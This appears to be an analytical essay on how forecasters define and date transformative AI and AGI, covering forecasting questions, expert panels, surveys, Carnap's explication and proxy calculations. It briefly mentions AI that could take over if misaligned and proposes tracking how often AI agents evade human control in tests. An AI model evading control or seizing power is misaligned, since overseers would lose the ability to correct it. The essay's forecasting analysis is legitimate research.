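Old computer games are also a surprisingly awkward test. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red*, a long adventure game, in about 112,000 steps. This was impressive for a general-purpose model, but it doesn't show that the model could explore every room of a different game within 100 hours.

Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, copies Metaculus's criteria for the harder question in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*. The criteria use the MMLU exam, which has a flaw the question's writers could not have foreseen: *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) checked the answer key and found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed. A system that answered every virology question correctly might therefore score below 75% and fail.

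The original question accepts either a public demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the developers. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he has chosen decide by majority vote. A bundle of tests still needs a small panel, but the panel's decision is much narrower than judging whether a change was "comparable to the Industrial Revolution". The official date is the day somebody first described the system in public, so the panel could rule in 2028 that weakly general AI arrived in 2026.

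On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed median forecasts of August 2028 for the weaker bundle and October 2032 for the stronger one. It has also shown earlier medians of September 2027 and November 2030. When the stronger bundle's median was November 2030, half of the probability lay between March 2028 and October 2036. About 1,800 people have forecast the weaker question and 1,900 the stronger one.

These dates depend on the slowest test. If a system has an 80% chance of passing each of four tests by a given year, and the chances are independent, it has only a

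0.8^4 ≈ 41%

chance of passing all four. If success on one test made success on the others certain, the figure would still be 80%. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since better reasoning helps with both exams and programming but does less for a robot's fingers. Forecasters consider conversation a serious hurdle by itself. In October 2025, the median for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029.

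An AI system could pass either bundle of tests without changing the economy, for example if a company built an expensive research system, published the results and never sold it. The question could also stay open during an industrial revolution. AI could run most of the world's laboratories while its developers refused to let it impersonate people, or saw no reason to teach it to play a 1980s Atari game.

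Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether its author will feel uncomfortable calling the system that meets Metaculus' criteria AGI. Traders put the chance at 76%. Only a handful of people took part, and they were partly predicting one person's feelings, so the figure is weak evidence about the tests. But the market illustrates how quickly the original vagueness returns once someone asks whether the precise question was a good substitute.

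### The verdict of a panel

A question writer can let experts settle the question when the time comes instead of choosing tests in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts on AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of whether most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, including accounting, law, editing and physics.

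In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The condition is easy to miss. For someone who holds both of the experts' median views, the chance of a positive verdict by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

and the year with an even chance is later than 2050.

The expert panellists have a definition, but they still have to interpret it. A primary school teacher explains fractions but also separates fighting children, so panellists might disagree about whether the job is mainly physical. It is also unclear how to identify the 90th-percentile therapist, since an examination might rank therapists differently from the health of their patients five years later. Because the AI has to excel in *every* eligible occupation, a dispute over a single one can change a panellist's vote.

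A majority vote hides these disagreements and still produces a date. Suppose 45 of 100 panellists are satisfied in 2032 and another 10 wait until 2044 because they want to see AI win jury trials. The official date is then 2044. If six doubters had left in 2033 and the institute had replaced them with people already satisfied, the date would have been 2033, even though AI would be the same in both cases. Forecasters therefore have to predict who will be on the panel and how strictly its members will interpret the definition, as well as what AI can do.

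People's standards may also change over time, which a written definition can limit but not stop. Some DealBook panellists were ready to say in conversation that AGI already existed. METR's staff and Anthropic's leaders found it hard to say whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, even with access to internal data.

The question could resolve "yes" without a transformation, because AI might satisfy the panel in 2035 and still be too expensive, or illegal, to use in most offices. A group of AI systems might also make science ten times faster but remain poor therapists, in which case the panel would correctly vote "no". The institute's standard is still much closer to economic importance than the Metaculus bundles are, because AI that met it could do a large share of the world's paid desk work.

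The forecasts may also predict dates that are too late for reasons unrelated to the definition. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. Some experts consulted for the essay thought this might be one long run of related errors rather than a flaw in the forecasters' methods.

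### A description in a survey

Surveys can ask when something will happen even if no one will officially declare that it has. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labor". The first exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the second when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both, AI Impacts tells respondents to consider whether the automation is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it.

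*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Of those invited, 2,778 people, or about 15%, responded. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

The two dates are 69 years apart, yet the descriptions seem to refer to almost the same machines. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation. Coordinating the tasks might be difficult, but that is also a task, and it seems unlikely that machines would need seven decades to learn it.

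Grace and her colleagues could not say what caused the gap, but the questions differed in more than their definitions. Before respondents gave a date for full automation, they had to consider particular occupations, including one they expected to be among the last automated. Somebody who has just tried to imagine an automated surgeon or AI researcher may well give a later date than somebody thinking about "tasks". Also, only the question on high-level machine intelligence told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

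Wording also affected how fast AI researchers' opinions seemed to be changing. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, while the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

Since AI Impacts appointed no judge, it has had to decide itself whether early forecasts came true. The 2016 survey included milestones such as beating professional game testers at every Atari game. In *Atari early* (AI Impacts, 2020), the group treated that milestone as reached before the date by which respondents had given it a 50% chance. The group was less sure about the strategy game *StarCraft*, where AI had come close to the milestone but had not met it exactly as described. Whether AI can do "every task" will be much harder to judge than whether it has reached a milestone in one video game.

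Under a literal reading of its definition, high-level machine intelligence could arrive with no effect on the world, because the machines only need to be feasible. AI could also transform the world without meeting the definition if people remained better at one obscure job. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that AI that complements human workers on some tasks could be transformative without outperforming them at every task.

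The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a 2026 survey that asked academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public about both AI's abilities and economic growth. The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 and the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year. The economists' reasons for doubting that growth would explode included ageing populations, wars and the years it takes to build power plants. Some also pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained growth above 10%. These respondents would give an early date if asked when AI will become impressive, but a late date, or none, if asked when growth will explode.

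### How much the wording changes the answer

The 2022 persuasion tournament provides a cleaner test, because its organisers asked the same group about several versions of the event. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports the answers from a survey at the end of the tournament. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that caused a comparably profound transformation "in economic terms or otherwise". They gave a 3.75% chance of "transformative AI" by the same year, defined as world GDP exceeding 115% of its highest level in any earlier year.

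This difference isn't necessarily a mistake. AI could replace human labour without fast growth if governments restricted it, and the words "or otherwise" cover transformations that GDP would miss. If every case of AI-driven 15% growth also counted as AGI, then the superforecasters' answers would imply that such growth follows AGI by 2070 at most

3.75 / 13 ≈ 29%

of the time. The label "transformative AI" may have contributed too, but the two definitions are different enough to explain a large gap.

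Other answers were inconsistent. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the probability for 2100 should be at least as high. Yet the superforecasters gave only a 3% chance of world growth above 15% by 2100. The tournament's experts were more inconsistent, giving 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. Both questions used the same measure of growth, but only one included the term "transformative AI". The term may have led people to think of AI and give higher estimates, while the question about GDP alone may have made them think of economic history.

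The answer format also affected the results. About 36% of the experts put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but 61% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI would arrive by the end of 2072. Two extra years can hardly explain a gap of 25 percentage points. Among superforecasters, the figures were 26% and 38%. People may agree with a survey statement without thinking it more likely than not, or they may choose cautious numbers when asked for a probability. Grace and her colleagues also varied the format in their survey, and AI researchers tended to give later dates when asked for the probability by a set year than when asked for the year of a set probability.

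Forecasts on Metaculus conflict in similar ways. In October 2025, the forecast for Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) was a 58% chance that the world economy would grow by at least 30% in one of the 15 years after human-level AI. A related question was how long after AGI world output would first be 25% above its previous peak. The median forecast was 3.4 years, with a 75% chance that it would happen within about 14 years. The lower threshold explains part of the gap, but asking how long something will take also encourages people to assume that it will happen.

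The median Metaculus forecast for "transformative AI" is much earlier than the one for explosive growth. On the same day in February 2026, the median for *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) was May 2040, over 19 years before the median for 30% growth.

Questions with nearly identical criteria can get different answers when different people forecast them. In December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* gave Barnett about a 16% chance of winning, which would require 30% growth by 2043. In May 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* gave a 25% chance of the same growth before 2035, even though that allowed eight fewer years. News about AI in the intervening months might have raised the forecasts, but the groups were also small, with 37 forecasters and 44 traders. A difference of ten percentage points between such sites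 is therefore weak evidence that wording affected anyone's judgement.

### Agreement, speed and closeness to the target

| Method | Agreement among judges | When it could settle | Closeness to an industrial-scale change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World or US growth | Very high | Months after the growth, but possibly decades after the AI | High for economic change, low for a loss of control |
| Bundle of tests | High for scores, lower for conversation | Within days of a demonstration | Low |
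| Expert panel | Uncertain, but a vote always gives a result | At the next poll | Moderate |
| Survey description | Low | No fixed time | High if respondents take it literally, but many probably don't |

A growth threshold is the best of these for deciding a bet between people who distrust each other. It is much worse for learning whose judgement to trust, because the answer may come too late to help anyone. Astral Codex Ten notes that both scientists and gamblers are reluctant to wait 50 years for a result. The August 2026 bet partly avoids this delay by using one country, a 15% threshold and a deadline only seven years away. But if Moll's side wins in 2034, that will be weak evidence about whether growth will explode in the 2040s.

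The bundles of tests should provide feedback sooner. If AI passes the weaker bundle in 2028, forecasters who expected that in 2040 will have a clear reason to reconsider, even though the tests have little to do with the Industrial Revolution. The expert panel is more useful for tracking AI that could do most office work, as long as the institute keeps the same definition and publishes how the votes split. A rise from 20% to 45% agreement would be informative even without a majority.

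Surveying people with a written description is the cheapest way to question thousands of them, and a description can cover cases that no statistic would show. But a date from such a survey is hard to interpret without knowing the question's exact wording and which questions came before it. The 69-year gap in the AI Impacts results is larger than most disagreements between AI optimists and pessimists.

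Forecasters can also combine questions, using a test for the AI and a statistic for its effects. The earlier of Metaculus's two sets of dates gives a 75% chance of the first general AI system by October 2036. If that system counts as human-level AI, and the 58% chance of explosive growth in the following 15 years applies to it, the chance of such growth by about 2051 is at least

0.75 × 0.58 ≈ 44%

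Forecasters who answered a separate Metaculus question in October 2025 gave a 43% chance that world output would double within four years at some point before 2050. The close match is partly luck, since the questions had different forecasters and covered somewhat different events. Splitting the forecast also makes disagreements easier to discuss. Caplan could accept the 75% and still reject the 44%, because he argues that building permits and other bottlenecks would hold back growth however capable the AI was.

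## Can the concept be made precise without losing its purpose?

The 2016 definition describes a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but nobody can settle a forecasting question based on it. Forecasters can settle questions about GDP or benchmark scores, though these are only loosely connected to such a change. In 2021 Karnofsky and his critic disagreed about whether it still made sense to forecast the date of transformative AI.

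Karnofsky, who had conceded that the term was too vague for superforecasters, relied on examples more than on the definition. His essays discuss PASTA and "digital people" (computer simulations of human minds) at length, and he expected these examples to show readers what kind of future he meant.

The critic doubted that such a term could support a forecast of "one number", the year of arrival. The objection to giving a single year is fair, because readers are likely to assume that it answers a precise question. Karnofsky's examples help with clear cases, such as telling PASTA apart from a better spam filter, but they don't help anyone decide whether AI that merely doubles economic growth is transformative.

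### A threshold chosen for planning

Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, met a similar objection to a different definition. By transformative AI he means AI capable enough to cause dramatic changes to civilisation. His examples of this point are when AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals that people did not intend), when it has made 50% of people permanently unemployable, or when it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this level because it matters for planning. People who work on the risks of AI often want their projects to produce results before then, and events are likely to disrupt projects that mature later.

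A commenter replied that these milestones differ greatly and that each is vague. People might argue for years about whether AI "could" take over, as they already do about whether AGI exists. It is also unclear how to tell someone permanently unemployable from someone merely unemployed. The commenter predicted that the milestones would become much less useful as people got close to them.

Ord agreed that his milestones were vague and could be reached at different times, but he knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. He wanted to estimate the deadline for making AI safe or pausing its development. If he instead forecast when AI will be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, he would still have to work out how that date relates to the deadline. The date could also depend on the last 1% of jobs, which have little to do with how dangerous AI is. People may insist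 on a human for those jobs because someone has to take legal responsibility or because the personal relationship matters.

The last few jobs can make a large difference to when AI reaches a threshold. Suppose AI can do 90% of remote jobs in 2032, and the share it cannot do halves every two years. It reaches 95% in 2034 but does not reach 99% until late 2038. If people never let AI do 2% of the jobs, AI never reaches 99%.

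This is a good argument against thresholds close to 100%, but a forecaster could avoid most of the problem by asking about 80% of remote jobs instead. Ord's other argument is stronger because it applies to any measurable threshold. Someone who forecasts when AI will be able to do 80% of remote jobs still doesn't know whether people will have any control over AI by then.

Kokotajlo made a similar choice in his essay against using GDP. He proposed defining a slow takeoff by several features of the period before the point of no return, including how aware people are of the risks and whether smaller accidents happen early enough to serve as warnings. He admitted that this definition had no precise resolution criteria, but he preferred the hard work of sharpening a definition that captures what people care about to the easier work of sharpening one that doesn't. This is sensible advice about where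 to start, but the hard work may not succeed, and until it is done nobody can use the definition to score a prediction.

### Blurred boundaries and split criteria

The commenter's objection to Ord combines two kinds of vagueness. A concept has a blurred boundary if it depends on one scale and nobody has said exactly where on the scale it begins. "Doubled technological progress" would have a blurred boundary if people agreed on how to measure progress but accepted "roughly double". A concept has split criteria if it depends on several things that usually go together but need not. "Grown up" is an example. A 17-year-old who supports a family and a 30-year-old who lives with his parents are each grown up in some ways, and measuring their ages more accurately would not settle which of them qualifies.

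Ord illustrates the blurred boundary of AGI by comparing it to a cloud on a mountain. From the valley, hikers can sensibly plan to rope themselves together inside the cloud and take photographs above it. Once they are in thin mist, they cannot agree whether they have entered the cloud. Ord thinks it is already debatable whether AI has reached AGI.

How much a vague threshold harms a forecast depends on how long the threshold takes to cross, compared with the forecast's uncertainty. Suppose everyone would agree that technological progress had doubled once it was three times as fast as today, and nobody would say so while it was less than 1.5 times as fast. If progress reaches 1.5 times today's speed in 2036 and three times in 2040, people can disagree about the date by up to four years. Ord's forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval that runs from 3 to 100 years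 away. A four-year disagreement hardly matters to a forecast that wide, though it would matter a great deal to someone in 2037 who wanted to know whether the threshold had been crossed.

Criteria that are met at different times can cause much larger disagreements, and making each criterion more exact doesn't shrink them. Suppose AI doubles the rate of progress in 2033, becomes able to take over in 2036, and leaves half of all people permanently unemployable in 2050. Transformative AI then arrives in 2033 if any one of these is enough, and in 2050 if all three are required. Ord joins his examples with "or", but his own forecast describes AI that could take over *and* is doubling the rate of progress. On these dates, that would be 2036, three years later than under "or". He calls the definition loose and may not have intended the difference.

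People expect some criteria for transformative AI to be met without others. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay thought there was only about a 20% chance that language models would push annual GDP growth above 20% within ten years, but about an 80% chance that risks from AI persuasion would materialise in that time, for example by influencing major political outcomes. This reader's forecast for transformative AI would therefore be about 20% or about 80%, depending on which of the two was used as the criterion.

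Ord's first milestone also can't be safely observed. Even if people agreed exactly what a takeover was, they could not find out whether an AI was able to carry one out by letting it try. They would have to infer this from smaller tests, and a more exact definition would only make that inference clearer.

### Carnap's four tests

Rudolf Carnap, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, developed a method called explication for replacing vague concepts with more exact ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, the first step is to use examples and informal explanations to clarify which uses of the old concept matter and for what purpose. The second is to propose a more exact concept for those uses. Carnap judged the replacement by four tests, each a matter of degree. The table applies these tests to two definitions of transformative AI.

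| Test | What it requires | World growth above 30% a year | Ord's planning threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Clear rules for applying the concept | High | Low |
| Similarity | Keeping the uses of the old concept that matter | Misses a takeover during ordinary growth | High for people planning work on AI risk |
| Fruitfulness | Being useful in theories and general laws | High in economics | Useful for planning, but hard to connect to a theory |
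| Simplicity | Being no more complicated than necessary | High | Moderate |

Carnap used simplicity only to choose between concepts that did about equally well on the other tests. He also allowed the replacement concept to differ considerably from the original. People once counted whales as fish, for example, but biologists found it more useful to exclude them. An economist could defend the growth threshold in the same way, by arguing that a concept that fits into models of the economy is worth having even if it excludes an AI takeover that happens at 3% growth.

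When biologists stopped classifying whales as fish, they moved them to a better category, mammals, and kept studying them. A forecaster who excludes takeovers from "transformative AI" similarly needs another category for them, such as Kokotajlo's point of no return, and a separate forecast of when it will come. Otherwise, readers who care mostly about takeovers will get a more precise forecast that leaves takeovers out.

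Carnap thought that one vague concept could have several good replacements for different purposes, as in his own work on confirmation. When scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, they may mean that the hypothesis is now likely to be true, or only that it is more likely than before. A positive test that raises a patient's chance of having a rare disease from 0.1% to 2% confirms the diagnosis only in the second sense. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap avoided this absurd result by noticing that some of the assumptions were about one meaning and some about the other.

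Forecasters make the same kind of mistake when they treat Cotra's date for software that *could* cause very fast growth as the date of the growth itself.

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that Carnap's method changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many such problems came from unclear language and would disappear once stated precisely. That may be true of some puzzles in philosophy, but a funder's worry about losing control of AI doesn't come from loose wording, and it remains after someone defines transformative AI as 30% growth. Similarity therefore deserves more weight here than it did for whales.

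Exactness can also be useful for purely practical reasons. Brun (2015) distinguishes making a term more exact for such reasons from explication, which improves a concept for theoretical purposes. MacAskill and Moll's bet on 15% growth is a practical case. They needed a rule for deciding who pays, and it would work equally well if they learned nothing from it about what makes a technology transformative.

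### Forecasting under several definitions

If no single definition is both exact and close enough to the original concept, a forecaster can give a date for each of several definitions. Kokotajlo, for example, publishes separate forecasts for different levels of AI. This works well when the criteria might be met at different times, because readers can use the date for the one that matters to them. It can also work for a blurred boundary if the forecaster gives dates for both edges, such as technological progress at 1.5 times and 3 times today's rate.

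Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be capable of a takeover in 2031, to double the rate of technological progress in 2034, and to raise world growth to 30% in 2048. If the forecaster summarised this as "transformative AI between 2031 and 2048", most people would take it to mean one event with an uncertain date. But the forecaster expects three events and may be fairly confident about each. Someone who needs to act before a takeover might conclude that they probably have about ten years left.

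Averaging forecasts across definitions is no better. If there is an 80% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 20% chance of explosive growth by then, the average of 50% is not the probability of either. It does make sense to average different people's forecasts when they answer the same question. Ord, for example, suggests combining the distributions that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023 for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs.

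A list of dates also makes it easier for people to choose the one they like. Ord worries that government ministers will respond to uncertainty by adopting whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. With several definitions, a minister could do this without disputing any forecast, by quoting the 2048 date for growth in a debate about controlling AI. A forecaster can make this harder by stating which decisions each date is relevant to.

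### Clusters of indicators

Another approach is to forecast several smaller events that would show which way the world is heading. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) propose using clusters of questions about such events to connect long-term scenarios, which are rich but vague, with forecasting questions, which are precise but narrow. Their example is a "triumphant" China, one of four scenarios for 2050 by the research organisation RAND. They suggested asking whether China would control a particular disputed island by the end of 2020, whether its GDP would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its global television network would have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America. None of these events defines triumph, but forecasts that all moved in the same direction would be a reason to reconsider American strategy.

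One practical reason for choosing events in the near future is that even the best forecasters do little better than chance when they predict geopolitical events three to five years ahead. Precise criteria make it possible to score a forecast for 2050, but the forecast may still be inaccurate.

For transformative AI, a cluster of indicators might include growth in electricity use, remote workers' wages, the time it takes to develop a drug, and how often AI agents evade human control in tests. The indicators can cover several criteria, so a forecaster doesn't have to choose one in advance. They can also show when the criteria diverge. If agents evade control more often while drug development stays slow, that suggests danger is growing without science getting faster.

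Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend choosing indicators that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but weakly with each other. A calculation shows why the second part matters. Suppose someone starts with a 30% chance of transformative AI by 2045, which is odds of 3 to 7. Three indicators then come out positive, and each is twice as likely to do so if transformative AI is coming. If the indicators are independent given the outcome, the odds become

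(3 / 7) × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 / 7

which is a probability of about 77%. If the indicators are really three measurements of the same thing, such as scores on three similar programming tests, they only count once. The odds become 6 to 7, or about 46%.

The figure of "twice as likely" is a judgement, because there is no record of past AI transformations to calculate it from. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective way to be sure the experts have chosen good indicators. They propose Reciprocal Scoring for such questions. Skilled forecasters form separate teams, and each team tries to predict the other's median answer. The organisers can score the predictions within days, even if the question is about 2050 or has no objective answer.

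Teams could use this method to forecast "transformative AI" without defining it, but their agreement would be hard to interpret. Each team would do well by guessing what the other thinks the term means. They might agree on Karnofsky's meaning, or on a much weaker one popular in the news. Karger and colleagues themselves warn that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions.

Forecasters already use question clusters for AI. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* describes a method from Metaculus and RAND that builds on Scoblic and Tetlock's work, and applies it to how AI will change now that companies sell AI agents as desktop products. That question is as open-ended as one about transformative AI but covers a shorter period. A cluster can break such a question into parts and show a change in direction early, but it can't produce an arrival date unless somebody also decides which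 combination of results would count as arrival.

### A proxy and its link to the target

A forecaster who wants a single probability can forecast a measurable proxy and then estimate how strongly it is linked to transformative AI. If *X* is the proxy and *T* is transformative AI, the calculation is

P(*T*) = P(*X*) × P(*T* if *X*) + P(not *X*) × P(*T* if not *X*)

where P means "the probability of". Suppose the proxy is AI that can do 80% of today's remote jobs by 2035, and the target is transformative AI by 2045. A forecaster gives the proxy a 50% chance. She thinks transformative AI is 70% likely if the proxy happens and 15% likely if it doesn't, since AI might reach that level a little late or transform the world by another route. Then

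P(*T*) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.425

or 42.5%. People can check in 2035 whether the proxy happened. No statistic supplies the 70% or the 15%, and the answer depends heavily on both.

| Chance of transformative AI if the proxy happens | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15% | 52.5% |
| 70% | 15% | 42.5% |
| 50% | 15% | 32.5% |
| 70% | 40% | 55% |
| 70% | 5% | 37.5% |

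The chance of the proxy is 50% in every row, so five people could agree about remote jobs and still differ by more than 20 points about transformative AI. The gap between the first two columns shows how much the overall chance of transformative AI depends on the proxy. In the second row the gap is 55 points, so raising the chance of the proxy from 50% to 60% raises the overall chance by 5.5 points. If the two columns were equal, news about the proxy would not change the overall chance.

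To judge whether a question is worth asking, Karger and colleagues divide this gap by the typical spread of forecasters' answers within each column. They call the result the Evidence Ratio. In their illustrative example, the chance of world economic growth above 15% by 2045 is 45% if AI scores above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030, and 10% if it doesn't. The gap is 35 points, so if forecasters' answers typically varied by 10 points, the ratio would be 3.5. A question about whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series would score about zero, because the result should not change anyone's forecast of growth.

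A high ratio shows that forecasters agree about the link, but they could all be wrong. AI has become very good at programming since 2022. Anyone who accepted the example's figures in 2022 and has since seen AI pass the test should now give a 45% chance of growth above 15% by 2045. Many people would probably decide instead that programming tests were weaker evidence about the economy than they had thought.

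A link can also weaken because the world changes. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls this problem "governance misspecification" when it occurs in law. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", initially defined as those capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that the government had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective. The definition was exact throughout, but it soon stopped picking out the computers the government wanted to keep from its adversaries.

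The target in the calculation is still vague, but the forecaster can show how much this matters. Suppose that, if the proxy happens, she sees a 60% chance of a clear transformation and a 20% chance of a borderline one. If it doesn't happen, the figures are 10% and 10%. Counting no borderline cases gives

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35%

and counting all of them gives

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%

The earlier figure of 42.5% counts half of the borderline cases. It is more honest to give a range of 35% to 50%, depending on how strictly the definition is applied. The width of that range comes entirely from the definition's blurred boundary.

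Researchers have begun to study these links directly. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the interviewees' views about the risk from AI. They estimated how informative each question was about whether AI will cause human extinction. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* proposes modelling such links with Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each event depends on others. These methods make people's assumptions explicit and easier to criticise, but they cannot replace the missing evidence about how often a given level of AI leads to a transformation.

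### Which decisions need a precise date?

Many decisions don't require as much precision as a scored forecast. Ord uses the example of writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real impact. He gives about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time. If transformative AI would make the book worthless, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. A somewhat looser definition might raise the chance to 30%, which would lower that figure to 70%.

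Whether this matters depends on the alternatives. Suppose the book would be worth *v* times as much as a project that pays off immediately, and *p* is the chance that transformative AI arrives first. The book is the better choice if

*v* × (1 − *p*) > 1

If *v* is 3, the book is better unless *p* exceeds two thirds, so no reasonable adjustment to the definition would change the decision. If *v* is 1.2, the definition could change the decision, because the book is worth 1.08 with a 10% chance of arriving too late but only 0.96 with a 20% chance, compared with 1 for the other project. Even then, choosing the wrong project would lose less than a tenth of the value. Ord thinks people's best option is often several times better than their second best, in which case a rough date is usually enough.

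Choosing the right event matters more than defining it exactly. A commenter on Ord's essay gave about a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. If that would make a book useless, a book that comes out in five years loses about half its expected value. But the event that makes a book useless depends on the book. One that urges governments to regulate AI becomes useless when governments can no longer control it, which might be before or after AI research is fully automated. Someone designing a retraining programme should worry about when employers stop hiring people, and someone saving for a pension should worry about growth and interest rates. Each can replace "transformative AI" with a narrower event that would disrupt their plans.

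Precise dates matter more when a decision has a fixed deadline. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks implies a 28% chance that it arrives during the current US presidential term and a 35% chance that it arrives during the next. The second figure averages nearly nine percentage points a year. A slightly stricter definition that delayed arrival by one year could therefore noticeably reduce the chance that the current administration has to deal with it. The same delay would hardly affect a funder's choice between projects that take 10 years and projects that take 40. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord said that transformative AI was likely a decade away, which is precise enough for the funder but not for the administration.

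Laws and company safety policies need exact thresholds so that people know when to comply, but they don't need an exact definition of transformative AI. A rule can require stronger security when a model passes a particular test of hacking ability, whether or not the model counts as transformative. Ord's hikers could likewise agree to rope themselves together as soon as they can see less than 20 metres ahead, without first settling whether they are in the cloud.
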